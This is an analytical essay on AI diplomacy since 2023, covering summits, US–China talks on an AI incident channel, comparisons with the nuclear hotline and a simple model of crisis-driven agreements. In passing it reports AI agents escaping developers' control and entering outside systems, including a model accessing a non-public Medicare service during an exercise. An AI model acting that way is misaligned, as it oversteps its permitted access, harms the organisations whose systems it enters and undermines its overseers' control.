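Even a well-chosen threshold can shift competition to whatever it leaves unlimited. The Washington Naval Treaty limited the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers, but for cruisers it limited only the size of each ship, to 10,000 tons, and its guns. The naval powers responded by building cruisers up to that size, and Britain, the United States and Japan did not agree to limit their total cruiser tonnage until 1930. Under a cap on training, AI companies could similarly use more computing power to let a finished model work longer on each problem.

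Finke would prefer, in principle, to limit what AI systems can do, for example by banning systems that can copy themselves without help. Such a rule would not become outdated as algorithms improved, but no one has yet defined those abilities precisely enough to stop a determined developer from evading the rule.

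## How fast AI diplomacy has moved since 2023

No two governments have agreed to a limit on AI that either could verify. Since late 2023, governments have mostly held talks and issued declarations. The table lists the main steps and marks each as a talk, a declaration, a working mechanism or binding law.

| Date | Step | Kind | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 Nov 2023 | Bletchley summit | declaration | 28 countries, including the US and China, recognise that advanced AI could cause serious harm |
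| 14 May 2024 | US–China talks in Geneva | talk | no second meeting for over two years |
| 17 May 2024 | Council of Europe convention | binding law for states that ratify it, once five have | human rights duties, no limit on capability |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul summit | declaration | 16 companies also make voluntary safety promises |
| 16 Nov 2024 | Biden–Xi statement | declaration | humans keep control over the use of nuclear weapons |
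| 10–11 Feb 2025 | Paris summit | declaration | the US and Britain decline to sign |
| 26 Aug 2025 | UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | working mechanism (panel), talk (dialogue) | 40 experts to assess evidence, plus yearly meetings |
| Feb 2026 | Delhi summit | declaration | voluntary aims |
| 14 May 2026 | Trump–Xi summit in Beijing | talk | agreement to open a dialogue |
| 20 Sept 2026 | first round of the dialogue, New York | talk | US proposes an incident alert system |
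| 25–26 Sept 2026 | US–China incident channel | mechanism, announced but not shown to work | agreement to set it up |
| 19 Nov 2026 | Trump–Xi summit in Shenzhen | declaration, reported by one side | humans stay involved in military AI decisions |
| 30 Nov 2026 | Britain's "Manchester Compact" | planned declaration | proposed for 2027 |

The only treaty in the table comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states. The treaty takes effect about three months after five signatories ratify it, at least three of them Council members. It opened for signature in September 2024 and still lacked those ratifications a year later, so it could not take effect before 2026. It does not cover national defence, and a country could comply with it while training the world's most powerful model.

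The four summits offer only weak evidence that small steps lead to larger ones. At Bletchley, governments concentrated on extreme risks. The French hosts of the Paris summit put more emphasis on investment and economic opportunity, and the Indian hosts of the summit after that emphasised development. These changes fit Leicht's argument that governments keep changing their minds about what AI is while their diplomats talk. No summit turned an earlier declaration into an obligation. The summits did leave some useful institutions behind. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley meeting.

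The UN panel is also modest. Its experts can tell governments what the evidence shows but cannot recommend particular policies, and the United States objected even to their appointment. The Manchester Compact is still only a plan. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants it to cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks, and will use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek support for it.

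### From Geneva to Washington

The talks between the United States and China matter most for a limit on advanced AI, but they started badly. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) explains that the Americans brought technical experts to Geneva to talk about extreme risks, while China sent foreign-policy specialists who wanted Washington to lift its controls on chip exports.

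Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to try again when they met in Beijing on 14 May 2026. That day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. China's foreign ministry confirmed five days later that the leaders had agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue.

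Nearly four months later, the dialogue had not begun. When journalists asked on 7 September about rumours of coming talks, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said only that the two sides were in communication (Shao and Feng, 2026, *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通*).

The first round took place on 20 September in New York, where Bessent was meeting China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, to discuss trade. Bessent proposed that each government alert the other to AI incidents that threatened national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, the two sides left out chip export controls, which had divided them in Geneva, and China did not immediately accept the proposal.

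Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry described the discussion as part of the eighth round of trade consultations. One advantage of this arrangement is that Bessent and He have the authority to make deals, which Asia Society found technical officials lacked. But neither is an expert in testing AI models, and a dialogue attached to trade talks could stop if the trade truce broke down.

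The two presidents met at the White House later that week. Xi urged that AI remain under human control, while Trump resisted new restrictions, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The US position was therefore less consistent than Bessent's proposal suggested. The headline of Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) describes Trump as publicly rejecting the guardrails that American officials were discussing with China.

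On the night of 25 September, the White House announced that the United States and China had established a dialogue and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. Beijing published its own version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which match closely except in two details. The White House promised the next exchange "by November", while Beijing promised it "in November". The White House also called the forum a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while Beijing kept the ordinary term.

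Wu reported that the governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. The memorandum would be useful if an AI-controlled weapon malfunctioned, but it is separate from the AI channel.

China expected to settle the details in November. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, cites someone involved in the Chinese negotiations as saying that time had been very short in September. The post proposes that the two sides first define what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if a government fails to report. Rules this specific would avoid the vague trigger that weakened the Chernobyl notification convention.

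### The Shenzhen meeting

Bessent described the American plans on 10 November. The two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. These export controls limit capability, but one country imposes them on the other, so they don't replace a limit that both accept.

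Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they wanted at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, Trump spoke against strong regulation of AI.

Bessent gave the most specific result, telling CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the agreement. One requires human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other requires it only for launching a "major military operation". The second might allow a single drone to choose its own target.

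China's official account is even vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi calling for coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention a military agreement. If Bessent's account is accurate, the understanding extends the 2024 statement beyond nuclear weapons. It may still require little change, because Pentagon policy since 2012 has been to keep "appropriate" human judgement over the use of force. That same week, American diplomats in Geneva opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons.

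### Whether the November round happened

The second round of the dialogue may not have taken place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not announced a separate date for it as of 17 November. Bessent's remarks after Shenzhen and Xinhua's account of the summit describe what the presidents discussed but don't mention a meeting of the dialogue. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as due that month.

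Neither government appears to have confirmed a November round by early December. China's commerce ministry publicly confirmed the September round within four days, so a substantial November meeting is less likely. Officials could still have met in Shenzhen without announcing it, or the two governments could count the presidents' conversation as the November exchange.

There is also no public evidence that the incident channel works. On 10 November, Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish. A week later, EconoTimes found that no public document explained who would staff it, which incidents would qualify or what either government should do after an alert. Berkowitz (2026) had noted some of the same gaps on 26 September in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, so little new information had become public in the following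 seven weeks.

These details affect whether the channel could prevent a crisis. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that unless the two sides agree on what warrants an alert and how to respond, one could mistake a technical failure for an attack. For example, if an American AI agent in training broke into a Chinese power company's network, Chinese officials would need to know whom to call, and the person who answered would need the authority to find out from the agent's developer what it was doing.

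A channel between governments also helps only once one of them knows about an incident. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records, but Australia's government did not learn of the intrusion until September. An alert system would have shortened that delay only if OpenAI had told American officials sooner. The United States and China therefore both need domestic rules that require companies to report incidents quickly, and each can write its own without negotiating with the other.

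The 1963 hotline opened 71 days after the United States and the Soviet Union signed the agreement to build it. The AI channel passed the 71-day mark on 5 December 2026. The delay is more likely to come from deciding who answers and what counts as an incident. The technology is probably no obstacle, since officials already have telephones and secure email.

### A comparison with the Cold War

AI diplomacy is moving much faster than nuclear diplomacy did by the most common comparison, though the result depends on which events are compared. The hotline agreement came nearly 18 years after the bombing of Hiroshima, while agreement on the AI channel came less than four years after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

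| Comparison | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Public arrival to direct channel | Hiroshima to hotline agreement: 17 y 10 m | ChatGPT to agreed channel: 3 y 10 m |
| Both rivals have the technology to direct channel | first Soviet test to hotline agreement: 13 y 10 m | DeepSeek-R1 to agreed channel: 1 y 8 m |
| Scientific breakthrough to direct channel | nuclear fission to hotline agreement: 24 y 6 m | AlexNet to agreed channel: 14 y |
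| Alarm to direct channel | Cuban Missile Crisis to hotline agreement: 8 m | Claude Mythos to agreed channel: 5–6 m |
| Public arrival to first international forum | Hiroshima to UN Atomic Energy Commission: under 6 m | ChatGPT to Bletchley: 11 m |
| Public arrival to first limit the rivals could check | Hiroshima to test ban: 18 y | none after 4 y |

AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system, persuaded many researchers to adopt the methods behind today's AI. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, was the first Chinese model that many people considered comparable to the leading American ones. Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, caused alarm in April 2026 with its ability to find and exploit software flaws.

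The first four rows all end with a direct channel, and AI diplomacy was faster in each, by a factor of about 1.4 to 8. The speedup looks larger when measured from Soviet and Chinese parity than from the alarm that came shortly before each agreement.

Even the smallest advantage may not be real, because the endpoints differ. The hotline agreement of June 1963 was a signed memorandum that specified cable routes and equipment, whereas the AI announcement of September 2026 was a few sentences in which the governments agreed to set up a channel. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the Washington summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. Moscow's acceptance of the hotline in principle, on 5 April 1963, is a closer match to the AI announcement. It came a little over five months after the Cuban crisis, and the AI channel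 came about as long after the alarm over Mythos.

The fifth row, on nuclear diplomacy, reverses the usual comparison. The UN General Assembly created its Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946, and in June the United States presented it with a plan to put dangerous nuclear activities under international ownership and inspection. By the end of that year the talks were effectively deadlocked. Starting early on an ambitious agreement did not produce one quickly, so how fast governments reached Bletchley is weak evidence of when they will accept limits.

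The last row is the most relevant to short timelines. The partial test ban of 1963 was a binding limit that each side could check for itself. If the first such limit on AI took as long after ChatGPT's release, it would come in November 2040. To arrive by mid-2028, Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder, it would have to take no more than about five and a half years, which is more than three times as fast as the test ban.

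The current pace of meetings looks too slow for that. Meeting every two months, as planned for September and November, would allow about nine more rounds before mid-2028. SALT I took only seven sessions, but the shortest lasted five weeks. The AI discussion in New York was part of a weekend of trade talks. Nine meetings of that length might be enough to define a reportable incident, but negotiating data centre inspections would require officials to work on the subject between meetings.

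### What the shocks of 2026 explain

Two shocks preceded the September agreement. In the spring, Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release because of its hacking ability. In the summer, the public learned of the Hugging Face hack and several other cases in which AI agents had entered outside systems. This sequence is some evidence about whether governments agree on large steps only after a crisis.

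The spring alarm better explains why the United States and China decided to talk than the summer incidents, which came after Trump and Xi had agreed to talks in May. On the eve of the Beijing summit, Singer pointed out that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Chinese models would probably soon be able to do the same. Bessent had warned that AI could help criminals attack American banks on a large scale. Because a hacker could use either country's models against both, the governments had a common interest in keeping the models out of the wrong hands. Bessent gave this as the purpose of the May agreement.

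Trump and Xi probably made the agreement in May because their Beijing summit was that month. They had been planning the visit since the previous autumn, and leaders like to have something to announce at a summit. But the two had also met in South Korea in October 2025 without announcing an AI dialogue, and the alarm over hacking helps explain why AI was part of the May agreement.

A slower change in expert opinion may also have helped. Singer reports that China had begun to invest more in AI safety and Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for extreme risks. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the lab's results resembled Anthropic's. Supporters of confidence-building hope to create this kind of shared technical understanding, but researchers in the two countries seem to have reached it largely through their own work.

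The summer incidents explain more about what the governments agreed in September. In May, Bessent had talked about outsiders getting hold of powerful models. By September, the two sides were discussing AI agents that escape their developers' control, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). An incident channel is useful for that danger because the government whose company loses control of an agent is likely to know first.

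Before the incidents, researchers had been recommending AI hotlines for years, and Xi's visit to Washington was already planned. In Kingdon's terms, the incidents gave officials a problem to which they could attach an existing solution. The announcement also followed weeks of public calls for stricter regulation. OpenAI's second training pause probably had little influence, since the company disclosed it only on 25 September, the day the White House announced the channel.

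Neither shock produced a limit on AI training. Believers in the crisis view can reply that both were too small. Mythos demonstrated a danger before it caused much harm, and the known victims of the summer's escaped agents were mostly companies and agencies outside China. That defence is reasonable, but it means the events of 2026 have tested only whether mild shocks lead to mild agreements, which both camps would expect.

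The 2026 talks seem only weakly connected to the Geneva talks of 2024, though supporters of small steps can claim Geneva as a foundation. By 2026 the United States had a different administration and sent different people, and the most visible lesson from Geneva was to leave chips off the agenda. If American and Chinese officials had met regularly in those two years, they might have settled some of the definitions before the summer incidents made them urgent.

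The months after September could provide clearer evidence for one of the two views. Officials should be able to agree on alert thresholds and staffing in ordinary meetings, without another shock, if steady contact is enough, but those details should stall as attention fades if agreement depends on alarm. The lack of visible progress by early December slightly favours the second view. But the presidents reached their reported understanding on military AI without any obvious new crisis, which suggests that regular summits can at least produce declarations.

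Trump and Xi have another opportunity to discuss AI at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce there, which will leave less time for AI.

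## How to divide effort between steady confidence-building and crisis preparation

Leaders' time is probably the scarcest resource in AI diplomacy. Governments also have few negotiators, treaty lawyers and engineers who understand AI, and the hours they spend on one project can't go to others. For a foreign ministry, the dispute between patient diplomacy and crisis preparation is therefore largely about what to fund next year.

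### What each option buys

| Option | Main cost | Benefit if no crisis comes | Benefit after a crisis | Serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint declarations | summit time | shows agreement on principles | little | steady diplomacy |
| Regular expert talks | a few specialists | shared testing methods | experts already know one another | mainly steady diplomacy |
| Tested hotline | staff on duty day and night | clears up misunderstandings | quick contact with the right official | both |
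| Shared incident definitions | months of expert work | consistent reporting | less argument over what happened | both |
| Trained inspectors | salaries, language training | can check voluntary steps | inspections start months earlier | both |
| Draft treaty clauses | a few lawyers | exposes disagreements early | less time spent writing | mainly crisis preparation |
| Emergency powers over AI companies | a new law | almost none | faster shutdown of a dangerous system | crisis preparation |

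The three options that both build confidence and prepare for a crisis are worth funding whatever one believes about timelines, but they take more work than they appear to. According to War on the Rocks, China and the United States announced a secure telephone link between their presidents in April 1998 and agreed on a defence line in February 2008. But in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

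Existing communication lines between the U.S. and China also connect people who may know little about AI. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* finds that these lines lack speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. These gaps would matter in a scenario described in Lawfare, where China learns that an AI system in a third country is accumulating money on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure, and Beijing and Washington may have only minutes to act together.

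Regular tests of the channel agreed on in September 2026 would show whether it works at all, and would reveal an unstaffed desk or an official with no authority to act. Operators on the Moscow–Washington hotline sent each other test messages every hour. Tests can't make a government answer during a quarrel, however.

Swaine (2024) argues in *Avoiding the Abyss* that the United States and China need more than a hotline to prepare for a crisis, and that each government should study how the other behaves in a crisis and put the results into manuals and guidelines. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing forum modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea. They say such talks survive when they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides. Even so, China suspended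 the maritime talks in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024.

Inspectors can start training before any treaty exists. In 2009, British and Norwegian experts practised inspecting the dismantling of a mock nuclear weapon, though no treaty required it. The United States and China could each rehearse inspections in their own data centres without the other's permission.

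The US–Chinese dialogue could hold about nine rounds before mid-2028. Officials could use the first two or three to settle alert thresholds and staffing and run a live test, then move on to inspection procedures. Proposing a training limit now would probably waste several rounds, since Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global AI rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

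### An illustrative model

How to divide the remaining effort depends on how much time is left. Suppose that crises capable of opening a policy window arrive at random, at an average rate of *λ* a year. AI passes the point of no return, after which an agreement would come too late, in *T* years. Governments need *m* years after a crisis to put an agreement into effect. A crisis therefore helps only if it comes within the next *T* − *m* years, and

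chance that a window comes in time = 1 − e^(−*λ*(*T* − *m*)).

The table uses *λ* = 0.15, or one such crisis every six to seven years on average. This figure is invented, and the results are an illustration rather than a forecast.

| Years until the point of no return (*T*) | Agreement takes 2 years | Agreement takes 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 20% |
| 3 | 14% | 31% |
| 5 | 36% | 49% |
| 10 | 70% | 76% |
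| 20 | 93% | 95% |

Saving eighteen months matters a great deal if AI is five years from the point of no return, but hardly at all if it is twenty years away. People who expect a long wait can reasonably put most of the remaining effort into steady diplomacy, while those who expect a short one should put more of it into responding faster.

Six months is plausible for a duty to report incidents, because the Chernobyl conventions took five months. It is very optimistic for a verified limit on training, since the INF inspectors alone took almost seven months to start work. Trained inspectors and tested methods would therefore shorten *m* more than a polished treaty text.

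### What the model leaves out

The formula gives the chance that a window opens in time, but governments waste most windows. If only a third of them lead to an agreement, which is roughly what happened after the three best-known nuclear accidents, the effective rate falls to 0.05 a year. With *T* = 5, the chance of an agreement in time is then 14% if governments take two years to reach one and 20% if they take six months.

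Preparation could also raise the share of crises that governments use, for example by helping investigators establish the cause or by building political support beforehand. If two-thirds of crises led to an agreement instead of one-third, the chance would rise from 14% to 26% even with the two-year delay. In this example, doubling this share helps more than saving eighteen months if *T* is above three and a half years, and less if *T* is below that. Crisis planners who work only on speed may therefore be neglecting the larger gain.

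Steady measures may also prevent crises, which counts as a loss in the formula. If better communication prevented one crisis in five, *λ* would fall from 0.15 to 0.12, and the chance of a timely window with *T* = 5 and *m* = 0.5 would drop from 49% to 42%. That is no reason to oppose a hotline, since a treaty is valuable because it reduces danger, and preventing a crisis does that directly.

Nobody knows *T* either, and using an average date is misleading. Suppose someone thinks the point of no return is equally likely to come in three years or in twenty. Averaging the results for the two dates gives a 54% chance of a timely window with a two-year delay and 63% with a six-month delay, a gain of nine percentage points. Putting the average date of eleven and a half years into the formula gives 76% and 81%, which overstates the chance of a timely window and roughly halves the apparent gain from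 moving faster.

The two unknowns are also linked, because faster AI progress would probably leave less time and cause more incidents. If *T* fell from ten years to five while *λ* doubled to 0.30, the expected number of crises before the deadline would stay the same. But the chance of a timely window would fall from 70% to 59% with a two-year delay, and only from 76% to 74% with a six-month delay.

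A crisis can also bring the deadline forward. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 essay, argues that an AI-assisted pandemic or cyberattack could increase spending on AI for defence. Military successes might have the same effect. The essay reports that language models made targeting with the US military's Maven system five times as fast, and a rival's generals would probably want the same advantage. If a crisis brought the point of no return forward by one year, it would have the same effect in the formula as adding a year to *m*. With *T* = 5 and *m* = 0.5, the chance would fall from 49% to 41%.

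### Four sets of recommendations

Leicht makes the sharpest recommendation, that research on international AI governance should largely shift from preventive agreements to preparing responses to crises. Leicht wants a stock of short emergency proposals, and wants governments that might mediate, such as Switzerland, Germany, Qatar and India, to understand AI better before a crisis.

Having many proposals is a sensible hedge. But Leicht wrote before the US and China agreed on an incident channel, and that agreement suggests that some modest preventive measures are achievable. Giving up such measures to write more emergency proposals would be a mistake, especially since the same officials could use the channel in an emergency.

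Wilkinson and colleagues propose a broader and more expensive programme. Besides treaty drafts, back-channels and shutdown procedures, they want investigators who can trace an incident to its cause and rapid-response teams, which the international network of AI safety institutes could host. Officials would rehearse the politics as well as the technical response, including how to explain an incident to the public without causing panic.

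Much of this would also be useful for ordinary accidents, so its value doesn't depend on a large crisis. The programme is less helpful to a government that can afford only part of it, because it gives little guidance on what to do first. The model suggests starting with whatever takes longest to build and can't be improvised, which probably means inspectors and investigators rather than communications plans.

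Some AI safety researchers have drawn up an agenda for warning shots. They would put more effort into detecting them through model evaluations, incident reports and whistleblower channels. They also worry that a steady stream of alarming test results will get people used to bad news, and suggest that safety institutes could instead publish one prominent report every six months. Research on climate communication supports this concern. Rachit Dubey and colleagues found that people saw climate change as more serious when a chart showed whether a lake had frozen each winter than when it showed gradually rising temperatures.

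The same agenda calls for a plan for the first 72 hours after an incident, covering who briefs officials, who explains the event to the public and which policy to propose. Early explanations tend to stick, but governments can take months to say publicly who was responsible, as the United States did after WannaCry. An advocate who blames AI on the first day and turns out to be wrong would make the next warning easier to dismiss. The plan should therefore include a way of saying that nobody yet knows who or what was responsible.

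Its proponents caution against relying on a warning shot and prefer strategies that would work without one. Yudkowsky and Soares go further on the If Anyone Builds It website and recommend acting on the warnings that already exist, partly because AI developers may be unable to learn much from a disaster. After a fire killed three astronauts in the Apollo 1 capsule in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line and changed the design. When an AI model misbehaves, its developers usually cannot trace the problem to a specific fault, so they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare.

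This weakens the case for waiting, but a crisis could still be useful to diplomats. Governments can stop an activity without knowing exactly why it went wrong, and an unexplained failure might be a better reason to stop than one that engineers could quickly repair.

*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* also favours acting now. It lists eight criteria for a useful warning, including that the event is sudden, comes early enough and turns people against further AI development. It applies most of them to pandemics, military uses and cyberattacks, and concludes that a useful warning may never come.

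Acting now still means persuading governments that currently oppose limits. Suppose campaigning has a 10% chance (another invented figure) of producing an agreement in time without a crisis. If a third of windows lead to agreements, *T* = 5 and *m* = 0.5, campaigning raises the total chance of an agreement from 20% to 28%. That is slightly more than the gain from cutting the response time from two years to six months. Campaigning would also build the support that helps governments use a crisis, so it makes sense even for people who expect limits to come only after a disaster.

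The recommendations can largely be pursued together because they call on different people. Campaigners can press for a halt while lawyers draft clauses and diplomats set up the incident channel. The main constraint is the time of senior officials, who would have to negotiate the channel, attend the exercises and approve the drafts.

### The moral objection

Planning around a disaster can seem callous. An AI crisis serious enough to change governments' minds might kill many people, and anyone who expects it to produce a treaty has a reason to tolerate the danger in the meantime.

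Neglect of this kind is a real risk, and politicians already have an incentive for it. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), by Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. It estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. A government could gain more credit for holding an AI summit after an accident than for the work that would have prevented the accident.

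Advocates might also exploit people's fear. The economist Milton Friedman wrote in 1982 that what happens in a crisis depends on "the ideas that are lying around". The case for keeping drafts ready is similar. In *The Shock Doctrine* (2007), the journalist Naomi Klein argued that Friedman's followers had used disasters to impose free-market policies that people would otherwise have resisted. Critics of AI treaties could make the same charge against anyone who waits for a catastrophe with a finished text.

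Emergency planners have a good answer to the charge that preparing for crises is callous. They commonly treat prevention, preparation, response and recovery as parts of one job. Hospital staff who rehearse for a train crash don't want one, and if they refused to rehearse, more people would die if one happened. Wilkinson and colleagues likewise say that crises are not desirable, and call their approach "explicitly second-best" to agreeing in advance.

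The hospital comparison is less reassuring about the risk of neglecting prevention, because a hospital does not rely on train crashes to win support for its plans. One safeguard is to bar crisis planners from drawing on the prevention budget. Another is to require people who discover a dangerous flaw to report it immediately, even if an accident might have helped their cause.

Preventing exploitation requires different safeguards. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to define in advance what would trigger emergency powers, and to let courts and the public scrutinise how those powers are used. Governments could also publish draft measures while people are calm enough to criticise them, and make any measure adopted in an emergency expire unless legislators renew it.

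The proposed measure should also address the danger that the disaster revealed. Halting training would be a reasonable response if a model escaped during training, but a weak one if a trading program crashed the markets. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the invasion of Iraq as proof that a shock can produce a drastic response, but it is also a good example of what the critics fear. To use a lesser AI disaster honestly in arguing for a ban on superintelligence, campaigners would have to admit that superintelligence had not caused it and support the ban with separate evidence.
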